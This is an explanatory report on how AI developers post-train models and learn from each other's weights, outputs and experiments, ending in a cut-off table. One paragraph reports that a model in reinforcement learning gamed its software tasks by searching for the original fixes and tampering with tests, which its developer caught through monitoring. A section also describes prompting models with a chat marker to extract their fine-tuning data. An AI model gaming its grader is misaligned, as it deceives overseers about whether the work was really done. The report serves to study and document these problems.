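Training a general assistant requires several kinds of score. Microsoft AI trained a reward model on human ratings, used language models as judges, and wrote programs to check simple instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". The company gives an unsafe answer the lowest possible reward, whatever its other scores, because a well-written unsafe answer could come out ahead if the scores were added together. In an audit of a sample of responses, the reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of those that broke the company's safety policy. For some other prompts, a secondary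 score counts only when all the attempts tie on the more important one.

The AI judges tended to favour longer answers with more formatting, so the company penalised answers outside a normal range of lengths for each prompt. For style, it found that a scale of 0, 1 and 2 worked better than a finer one because it was harder for the model to exploit. It published examples from its style guide, such as using few emojis and avoiding sycophantic introductions, but not the full guide.

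Combining skills in one model also took experimentation. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and competitive programming, one for software tasks and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on examples of all three specialists' work. The company found that it should balance the mixture by number of examples, not by tokens. Helpfulness and safety made up 33 per cent of the examples but only 2 per cent of the tokens, because reasoning answers are long, so a developer who balanced by tokens would probably have added far more helpfulness data. In the final round of reinforcement learning, the company had to keep some science and coding problems in the mixture to prevent the model's reasoning from slowly getting worse.

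*Tulu 3* (2024) is one of the fullest open recipes for this stage, with public data, methods and findings. It notes that most successful models are released with limited information about their post-training data, code or recipes. Earlier open projects did well on chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. With a recipe like this, a newcomer can start from a data mixture that works, although a different base model or different priorities may require another mixture.

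### Preferences that are hard to write down

If a developer could write down everything people value in an answer, an outsider would need only the document. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of what people value can be written down. They built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields from 2.8 million texts and 317 million real judgements of them, such as whether a software project accepted a code change or how many readers upvoted a story.

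Each task has three predictors. The first uses only programs, which can check, for example, whether a code change passes its tests. The second adds criteria written in plain words and applied by a language model, such as whether the programmer explains what changed and why. The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements, so it can learn patterns that nobody has described. A predictor's score is how often it ranks a text that people preferred above one they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

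For upvotes on short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

The share that written criteria missed was largest in peer review and creative writing, at 34 to 39 per cent. It reached 28 per cent on some software tasks and 26 per cent on some mathematics tasks, even though developers often treat these fields as easy to check. For jokes, written criteria captured a surprising 85 per cent or so of what predicted upvotes. The missed share tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

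Finding more criteria would probably have helped Spangher and colleagues little. Going from 8 criteria to 144 on the story task raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that an endless search would reach 0.668. A more serious worry than missing criteria is that the trained model may exploit cues unrelated to quality. The researchers estimated that removing all such cues would lower its score to about 0.73. If the criteria still scored the same, their share would rise to about 72 per cent. The researchers claim only that several other explanations for the remainder failed, not that it is tacit knowledge.

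If the gap is real, a developer who trains a model only against written rubrics will miss part of what people like. Human ratings can capture some of it, and Microsoft AI kept a reward model trained only on human ratings alongside its AI judges. A rival could therefore acquire some of a developer's unwritten judgement by copying the ratings or the reward model, even if neither side could put that judgement into words.

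### The GRPO objective

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so the developer relies less on human ratings. Microsoft AI started from this version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

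$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

In GRPO, the model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem. Attempt $y_i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens and earns reward $R_i$. Its advantage, $A_i$, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two attempts out of eight are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens in any false steps on the way to a right answer. PPO trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt will go, while GRPO uses the group's average instead.

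As in PPO, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less likely a token has become since the model generated it, and clipping limits the ratio's effect. The fraction at the front divides by the total number of tokens, so each token counts equally. The original GRPO averaged within each attempt first, which gave each token in a long attempt less weight.

If every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. To avoid wasting compute on such problems, Microsoft AI first has the model attempt each problem 16 times and drops the problem unless between 5 and 80 per cent of attempts succeed. It then has the model attempt each remaining problem 128 times and keeps the problem if between 10 and 80 per cent succeed.

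### What Microsoft AI had to add

The company's model had never seen a worked example of long reasoning, so it needed thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, and several things went wrong along the way:

| Failure | Remedy | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices become too random or too repetitive | A controller adjusts the upper clipping limit | Target entropy of 0.3 |
| Gradients suddenly become enormous | A second, outer clip on $\rho$ | $\rho$ of at most 50 |
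| Training diverges within a few steps because it includes tokens the sampler had excluded | Exclude the same tokens in training | Sampler keeps the top 97% of probability |
| Foreign words appear in the reasoning and training becomes unstable | A reward for consistent language | 0.005 off for each non-English word |
| A run collapses, and earlier checkpoints already contain the fault | Self-distillation | About 1 million reasoning traces |

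Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If it falls too low, the model keeps making the same attempt and stops discovering better ones. DAPO, a recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by using separate upper and lower clipping limits, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Microsoft AI adopted the idea but found the upper limit hard to set, since entropy exploded when it was too high and collapsed when it was too low. The company therefore uses a controller that raises the upper limit slightly whenever entropy is below a target and lowers it whenever entropy is above. In its settings, the lower limit stays at 0.4 and the upper limit moves between 2.5 and 5. The controller removes the need to set the upper limit by hand, but someone still has to choose the target entropy.

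The outer clip covers a case that GRPO leaves unlimited by design. Suppose a token belongs to a bad attempt, with an advantage of −1, and has since become 1,000 times as likely. With an upper limit of 2.5, the objective takes the smaller of −1,000 and −2.5, so this one token can overwhelm the rest of the batch. PPO's inventors left such cases unlimited so that the model could correct its mistakes quickly, but Microsoft AI found that they sometimes caused catastrophic spikes. The outer clip excludes the most extreme cases from training.

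Self-distillation means training a model on the output of an earlier version of itself. After a collapse, the company couldn't always return to a recent checkpoint, because the damage often began many steps before it showed. Instead, it collected successful reasoning from the failed run, fine-tuned a clean mid-trained model on it, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. Examples from very early in the run made the model noticeably worse, while examples from only the last checkpoint led to weaker results once reinforcement learning resumed. Examples from a range of strong later checkpoints worked best, perhaps because their variety left the model more to explore. The same method let the company carry its progress to each new base model.

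### When training and serving software disagree

Serving software generates the attempts, and training software then recalculates the probability of each token. Before the first update, $\rho$ should equal 1, but the two programs use different kernels and round differently, which shifts it slightly. If one program's probabilities were 0.1 per cent higher for every token, it would assign a 10,000-token answer a probability about 22,000 times as high as the other program did. Real errors partly cancel out, but they can still accumulate and ruin a training run.

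Dropout causes a similar problem, because its randomness gives the same text a different probability each time. Huang and colleagues switched it off for this reason. Microsoft AI found a high dropout rate of 0.15 useful during self-distillation, which doesn't use the ratio, but an engineer who carried that setting into reinforcement learning could easily cause this problem.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested a fix from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which had traced much of the mismatch to the model's last layer and switched that layer to 32-bit numbers in both programs. In one experiment, this raised the estimated limit of the model's success rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The value of the fix depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues added it to their finished recipe, it made little difference to a model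 with 8 billion parameters, though it helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

In 2026 Microsoft AI reported using 16-bit BF16 numbers in both programs, after finding that lower precision made the mismatch worse. It also used routing replay, a 2025 technique that records which experts each token used during generation and uses the same ones in training. Without it, a small rounding difference can make a router choose a different expert. As the company added such fixes, its runs collapsed less often.

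The company found that foreign words in a model's reasoning coincided with jumps in the disagreement between its two programs. A newcomer might miss the cause, because the foreign words look like a problem with the data.

### Laws for reinforcement learning

Developers had no equivalent of the Chinchilla rule for reinforcement learning, so Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta during the study, looked for one. They fitted the success rate $P$ on held-out problems with

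$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max} - P_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the compute used, $P_0$ is the starting success rate and $P_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, a run achieves 50 per cent of the gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80 per cent at twice that compute and 94 per cent at four times. Unlike a scaling law for pretraining loss, the curve describes a single model on a fixed set of problems.

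The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The cluster that pretrained Microsoft AI's model could supply that many in about two days, while a group with 64 of the same chips would need more than eight months. Most experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and a public set of 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing. The researchers first tested individual changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tested the recipe with one part at a time switched back to its original version, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

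| Run | Data used for the fit | Prediction tested up to |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL and versions with one part replaced | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours |
| Largest 8-billion-parameter run | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours |

In each case, the later results closely followed the predicted curve. The fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 between three repeats of ScaleRL, so smaller differences between recipes could be chance. Each prediction extended a run already under way, to at most about three times the compute used for the fit. The predictions therefore extrapolate much less far than pretraining forecasts, which extend from small models to large ones. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that cover model size and pretraining compute to future work.

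Even so, the method can prevent the expensive mistake of choosing settings based only on short runs. Small batches and short answers looked better at first, but larger batches and longer answers reached higher ceilings. Most other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

ScaleRL reached a ceiling of 0.61, higher than GRPO, DAPO and the other published recipes in the comparison. Part of the difference came from its loss. With DAPO's loss, the model stops learning from some tokens once they pass the clipping limit, while ScaleRL's loss caps their influence but still lets the model learn from them. This change raised the ceiling substantially in early experiments. But when the researchers put DAPO's loss back into the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, although progress was slower. They still preferred ScaleRL's loss because it was less sensitive to the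 clipping limit, and so needs less skill to tune.

In a report published eight months later, Microsoft AI still used GRPO-style clipping, with its controller setting the limit. It also averaged the objective over all tokens in a batch, whereas Khatri and colleagues got the highest ceiling by weighting each problem equally. Both recipes worked over long runs, so there may be several good ones, and a developer might do better to copy one complete recipe than to combine parts of several.

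### Environments, graders and tasks

Even a complete training recipe leaves out the problems the model practises on. For software engineering, each problem needs an environment, which is an isolated copy of a code project with everything installed, and a grader that runs tests on the model's changes. Microsoft AI built these from pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to public projects:

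| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million |
| Suitable changes with a linked problem report | 4.87 million |
| Software agent builds a working environment | 2.08 million |
| Tests can distinguish the broken code from the fixed code | 745,452 |
| Environment and grader pass repeated checks | 265,617 |

The company also assembled more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, 160,000 competitive programming problems and 130,000 tool-use tasks. Its report explains how to build such a collection but doesn't include one. A rival could start from the same public pull requests, but it would need its own agents, computing power and checks. Some of the other problems came from commercial suppliers.

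Many of the tasks needed repair. Some problem reports were as vague as "fix things", so the model would have had to guess what the hidden tests checked. The company used an agent to rewrite the weak reports. For science problems that its strongest model usually got wrong, it asked a judge to choose between the model's most common answer and the official one, without saying which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the company dropped the problem because the official answer was probably wrong.

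The model also cheated by searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the project's stored history, and tampering with the tests. Microsoft AI discovered this by having a language model review the attempts and people check the ones it flagged. The company restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before grading. An outsider can copy those measures from the report. But restoring the files doesn't stop a model from altering the testing software itself, so the company still monitors attempts and adds new checks.

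## What released model weights reveal

A developer can keep its data, environments and graders private and still release the finished weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, study it and train it further. A follower can then skip much of the work of building such a model, but won't necessarily learn how to do that work.

### What a release contains

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by Mira Murati, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up nearly 2 terabytes. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists a compressed version, extra layers that speed up serving by guessing several tokens ahead, and support in four popular programs for running models. A release like this also needs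 a tokenizer and a configuration file, which tells the software how to assemble the layers.

Outsiders can learn very little about the training data from the release. Thinking Machines Lab gives a total of 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, but NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of each type as "Undisclosed". The lab's *Training Data Documentation* says that cleaning "may include deduplication and filtering", which is true of nearly every model. The programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the document. Weights-only releases also usually omit the training code, intermediate checkpoints and failed experiments.

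The Allen Institute for AI releases much more with its OLMo models. For OLMo 2, it published 22.4 terabytes of pretraining data and 5.14 terabytes of mid-training data, along with 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference tuning and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. It also released training code and intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore repeat a stage of training and check the result. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) repeated the supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter version in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Their copy scored 61.2 per cent on MMLU and 73.8 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, against 61.3 and 74.1 for the official model. They could then change the data and measure the effect, which nobody can do properly with Inkling.

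### Starting from someone else's model

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code, then extended the length of text it could handle and briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. A long stage of reinforcement learning followed, in which the model used the same tools as Cursor's customers.

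| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 |

Cursor measured these scores, and each model's developer reported the figures in brackets. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi did in Cursor's test, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. The largest gain was on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work. Cursor wanted the model to do this kind of work, but a general test would probably show a smaller improvement.

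Starting from Kimi saved Cursor some compute, but it probably saved more in know-how. According to VentureBeat, Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2, which means Cursor used about three times as much for its own training. Cursor didn't have to design an architecture, search for a general data mixture or keep a full pretraining run stable.

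Kimi's weights gave Cursor little help with later problems. Cursor found that a fast approximate form of division made reinforcement learning diverge after roughly a hundred steps with one 4-bit number format, but not with an 8-bit format. The model also developed unwanted behaviors, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, which Cursor had to add rewards to discourage. To train the model under realistic conditions, the company ran hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines at once in each of several clusters.

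Other American companies mostly use Chinese models without training them so heavily. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Coinbase halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and another Chinese model, Fortune (2026) reported in July. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, American companies sent more than 30 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models every week from early February 2026, according to Quartz (2026). OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though. Among businesses that pay for AI through the finance company Ramp, only 6.1 per cent paid for platforms that serve open models in July, Fortune (2026) reported in August. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face (Luong, 2026). Many of these are probably small adaptations that took little skill or compute.

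### Learning from outputs and probabilities

An open model can also act as a teacher. Besides ordinary distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher model's text, RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* describes an older, technical kind, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The two losses for a single token are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log q(y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{probabilities}} = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$$

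where $p$ is the teacher's probability, $q$ is the student's, $y$ is the token the teacher wrote and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.3. A student that trains on the text sees only one of the two words and needs many similar passages to learn how the teacher divides its choices. A student that trains on the probabilities gets the whole division from one passage.

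In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the OLMo models, explains that companies selling access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this method needs. Anyone with a model's weights can compute them. The method is awkward if the two models use different vocabularies, because their probabilities refer to different tokens. Cursor used the method within a single model by training new layers, which predict upcoming tokens, to match the main output layer's probabilities.

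Thinking Machines used the simpler kind of distillation. It pretrained Inkling from scratch but began post-training with text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) and the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. In the company's own comparison, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, against 51.3 for Kimi K2.5, but 46.0 against 50.2 on a set of very hard exam questions when both models could use tools. A student model can therefore outperform its teacher on some tasks, though much of Inkling's advantage must come from its own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

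### Reading the configuration

Thinking Machines writes that Inkling's mixture-of-experts layers largely follow those of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open model. Each layer has 256 experts, 6 of which process any given token, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. Inkling balances the load across experts without adding a penalty to the loss.

Outsiders can find finer details in the released files. Raschka noticed, for example, that Inkling normalises the embeddings, a step that appears both as a configuration setting and as a separate operation in the code. A rival can copy that step quickly, but the files don't show how much it helped, what alternatives Thinking Machines tried, or whether it would help a model of another size. The company disclosed its choice of optimisers separately.

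### Recovering fine-tuning data from the weights

Researchers have begun to use model weights to work out what data a developer trained on. A tokenizer gives clues to the proportions of the data mixture, and the weights can sometimes reveal more specific details of later training.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the fact that many developers release a model both before and after fine-tuning. The difference between the two sets of weights shows which way the hidden data pushed the model. Morris and colleagues took a pool of public documents, had the fine-tuned model label them, and calculated how training on each one would move the original weights. The basic score for document $x$ is

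$$s(x) = g(x)\cdot(\theta_{\text{final}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $g(x)$ is the direction of that movement. If fine-tuning changed two weights by 3 and −1, a document that would change them by 2 and 0 scores 6, while one that would change them by 0 and 2 scores −2.

Choosing the documents with the highest scores worked badly because they were too alike, and in one test it did worse than choosing at random. Morris and colleagues instead built up a set of documents whose combined effect on the weights matched the difference between the two sets of weights. They had no intermediate checkpoints, so they made substitutes by blending the two sets in different proportions.

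They tested the method on GPT-2 models with 355 million parameters that sorted texts into categories. From 10,000 Wikipedia passages they selected 1,000, trained a new model on them, and measured its accuracy:

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

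The selected passages closed 64 per cent of the gap between random and true data on news topics, but only 41 and 33 per cent on the other two tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that those two are harder because they have more categories, but this can't explain the result for film reviews, which have only two categories. Part of the remaining gap may come from the number of examples, since the original models trained on 10,000.

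None of the true training data was in the pool for these tests, so the method found a substitute for it. The method also needs the weights from before training. For pretraining, those would be the random starting weights, which developers rarely release, and the hidden data would be trillions of tokens instead of thousands of examples. The method is therefore a much smaller threat to a pretraining mixture than to a fine-tuning set.

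### Getting a model to repeat its lessons

Barbero and colleagues found a simpler way to extract post-training data. Chat models learn a template of special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Developers generally introduce these markers only in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. Given only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model generates a user question and then answers it. Many of these outputs closely resemble real training examples.

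To measure this, Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and looked for the nearest match to each one in the model's fine-tuning data, which they could do only because OLMo's data is public. They compared the texts by meaning, as Microsoft AI did when it looked for duplicates with little shared wording. They estimate that comparing the spelling would have missed at least 90 per cent of the matches. In one match, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect answer options.

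They then tested whether the samples were useful for training. They filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5 and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of them:

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |

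The extracted data was nearly as good or better on most of the eight tests, but much worse at teaching the model to follow precise instructions. Barbero and colleagues suspect that their method produced too few examples of such instructions. Gemini's filtering may also have improved the data, so the scores don't measure extraction alone.

The method also worked on a model trained with reinforcement learning, which is surprising because that kind of training doesn't directly reward a model for reproducing the questions. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 public problems, extracted the same number of problems from the trained model, and used those to train a fresh copy of the original. The copy performed about as well as the first model on four mathematics tests.

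This weakens the protection a developer gets from withholding its post-training data. The method works less well for software engineering, because even if a model repeats the problem report, a rival would still have to build the environment and the grader. It also doesn't transfer directly to closed models, because their developers control the template.

### How much distillation explains

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. OpenAI made similar accusations that month. The Economist reports that both companies say distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close behind, and that American officials largely agree. An American official described "a cottage industry" of small Chinese firms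 that coordinate distillation and conceal their customers' identities.

Distillation would plausibly help because American developers have already paid experts to write worked solutions and used a great deal of compute on trial and error. A rival can give the finished model the same tasks, collect its answers, and keep its own scarce chips for training.

Lambert accepts that this happens but doubts that it is crucial. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks this amount could meaningfully improve a model, since OLMo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have obtained less than 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected a negligible effect on its next model.

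In August 2026, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation's effect on performance was shrinking. Distilled answers mainly help a model get started in a new field, such as advanced physics. After that, reinforcement learning requires the model's own attempts, which a developer can't replace with another model's. As the reinforcement learning stage has grown, distilled text has accounted for less of the final performance. Lambert also thinks that Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two strong Chinese models.

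Neither side has direct evidence of the size of the effect. Anthropic's figures measure how often the accounts used Claude, not how much this use improved the resulting models, and they exclude any use that Anthropic didn't detect. Lambert infers the effect from his own experience and from what Chinese developers publish, and they may not publish everything. Both also have a stake, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and Lambert builds open models that rely on text from other models.

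### Whether a follower learns to build the next model

Microsoft AI avoided distillation from other companies' models for a different reason. It argues that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It says imitation is faster but produces a model without the steerability and robustness needed for long runs of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI presents this as a design principle, not an experimental result. Its work on self-distillation gives some indirect support, because the choice of starting examples affected how well later reinforcement learning went, though those examples came from its own model.

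Inkling is evidence against a strong version of Microsoft AI's claim. Inkling and Microsoft AI's model each have about a trillion parameters and came out within about a month of each other. Inkling began post-training on outputs from another company's model and still went through a long stage of reinforcement learning. Its developer reports 54.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and 97.1 per cent on the AIME 2026 mathematics exam. Microsoft AI reports 52.8 and 94.5 per cent for its model. The companies used different data and test set-ups, so these scores don't show that distillation helped. A fair test would start with two copies of one base model, train only one of them on distilled examples, and then give both the same reinforcement learning until they stopped improving.

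Distillation may limit what the developer learns, even if it doesn't limit the model. Microsoft AI's engineers had to teach a model to reason without worked examples, and they learned how such training fails. A follower that starts with another model's reasoning can skip that stage, but it might be poorly prepared to teach a skill later that no available model has. Similarly, Cursor now has a lot of experience with reinforcement learning and continued pretraining, but building Composer 2 gave it no practice in choosing an architecture and a general data mixture from scratch.

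Distillation also takes skill. Lambert writes that a teacher's outputs can unexpectedly make a student worse, and that the leading open projects have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers. A smaller model is often the best teacher. A developer has to find which teacher works best by experiment, then filter the examples and build the rest of its post-training around them.

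*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that borrowing goes in both directions. Followers in either country could therefore lose a source they depend on. The blog Interconnected argues that ending distillation would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, and predicts that Chinese data suppliers would meet the new demand. Independent developers would suffer most, it argues, because large companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

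## What a developer learns from one model generation to the next

Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab saved a lot of work by building on other developers' models, but they also missed some of the practice that work would have given them. The value of such practice is hard to measure in AI because developers keep most of the relevant figures private. Economists have measured it in factories, where they can compare costs or prices with the number of units made.

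### Learning curves in chips and aircraft

A factory's cost per unit often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its experience doubles:

$$c = c_1 E^{-b}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a unit, $E$ is experience (usually measured as total output so far), $c_1$ is the cost when $E$ is 1, and $b$ sets the speed of learning. If $b = 0.32$, each doubling of experience multiplies the cost by $2^{-0.32}$, or about 0.80. Economists call this a learning rate of 20 per cent.

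Memory chips have a steep curve because a new production process wastes most of its output. As many as 90 per cent of the chips may be faulty at first, and under 10 per cent once engineers have adjusted the process. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 firms and seven generations of memory chip between 1974 and 1992, and found an average learning rate of 20 per cent. To separate a firm's own learning from what it picked up from others, they defined the experience of firm $i$ as

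$$E_i = Q_i + \alpha(Q_c - Q_i) + \gamma(Q_w - Q_c)$$

where $Q_i$ is the firm's total output so far, $Q_c$ is its country's and $Q_w$ is the world's. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ were both 0, firms would learn only from their own work. If both were 1, they would learn just as much from anyone else's. The estimates averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned more than three times as much from making a chip as it did when a rival made one.

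But a firm's rivals together make far more chips than it does. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 40 million. With both weights at 0.3, the firm has the experience of making 22 million chips, and more than half of that comes from its rivals. Taken literally, the formula gives a newcomer the experience of making 15 million chips before it has made any, so its costs would start only about 13 per cent higher than the firm's.

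Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge travelled. Chipmakers learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms, whose engineers changed employers less often, learned as fast as anyone else. This suggests that hiring wasn't the only channel, although Silicon Valley lore credits engineers who changed jobs or talked to friends at other firms. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares by assuming a particular form of competition.

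Experience with one generation of chip did little to reduce the cost of the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. One explanation they cite is that each product needs its own fabrication process and photomasks, the stencils that print the circuit. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* adds that chipmakers learned through deliberate efforts to improve their processes, not simply by producing more. It also found that some of this knowledge applied only at the site where a firm had developed the process.

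Firms can forget, too. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner, which needed more labour per aircraft after output fell. He treated experience as a stock that shrinks unless the firm keeps adding to it:

$$E_{t+1} = \delta E_t + q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the month's output and $\delta$ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. Benkard's estimate of $\delta$ was about 0.96, which means that a firm that built nothing for a year would keep about 61 per cent of its experience. At the chipmakers' learning rate, that would raise its costs by about 17 per cent.

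Other economists think the effect is smaller. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kleiner and colleagues, who also studied aircraft, argue that more detailed data and a better model of production can explain the lost productivity without any forgetting. If firms do forget, staff turnover may be a large part of the reason. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* studied ambulance companies and found that turnover contributed about twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills did.

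An AI developer makes few large models, so counting finished models would greatly understate its experience. Experiments are probably a better measure.

### The cost of finding out what works

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this earlier Epoch AI estimate with figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

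| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, the speed and utilisation of the chips, and the hourly price of renting them. For example, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on chips rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, would cost about $6.7 million. The utilisation and prices are assumptions, so the shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, and falls to about 12 per cent if that model's training is not counted among the final runs.

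Some of the remaining money went toward generating synthetic data and toward models that the companies never released, rather than toward knowledge. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, the cost of the final run badly underestimates the cost of developing a frontier model. DeepSeek said that its figure of about $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 excluded earlier research and experiments.

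If followers could copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. A low share could also mean that a follower is exploring its own ideas or repeating failures nobody told it about.

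### Five generations at Microsoft AI

Microsoft AI describes its real product as a "hill-climbing machine", meaning the whole process of building the data, software, evaluations and training tasks it uses to make each model better than the last. Versions 0 and 1 of its architecture were early prototypes on older chips. Most of the efficiency gain it measured after that came between versions 2 and 3, and the final step mainly made the model bigger.

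The company borrowed LatentMoE and its load-balancing method from others, so the improvement combined its own learning with other people's, as it did for the chipmakers. The company also says that it lists only the changes that affected its infrastructure, and that other changes contributed to the gains. A rival that copied only the listed changes might therefore gain less.

Microsoft AI also compared its final base model with an earlier one that had trained on the same amount of text. The table gives bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

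| Base model | Active parameters | Code | STEM | Mathematics | Questions and answers |
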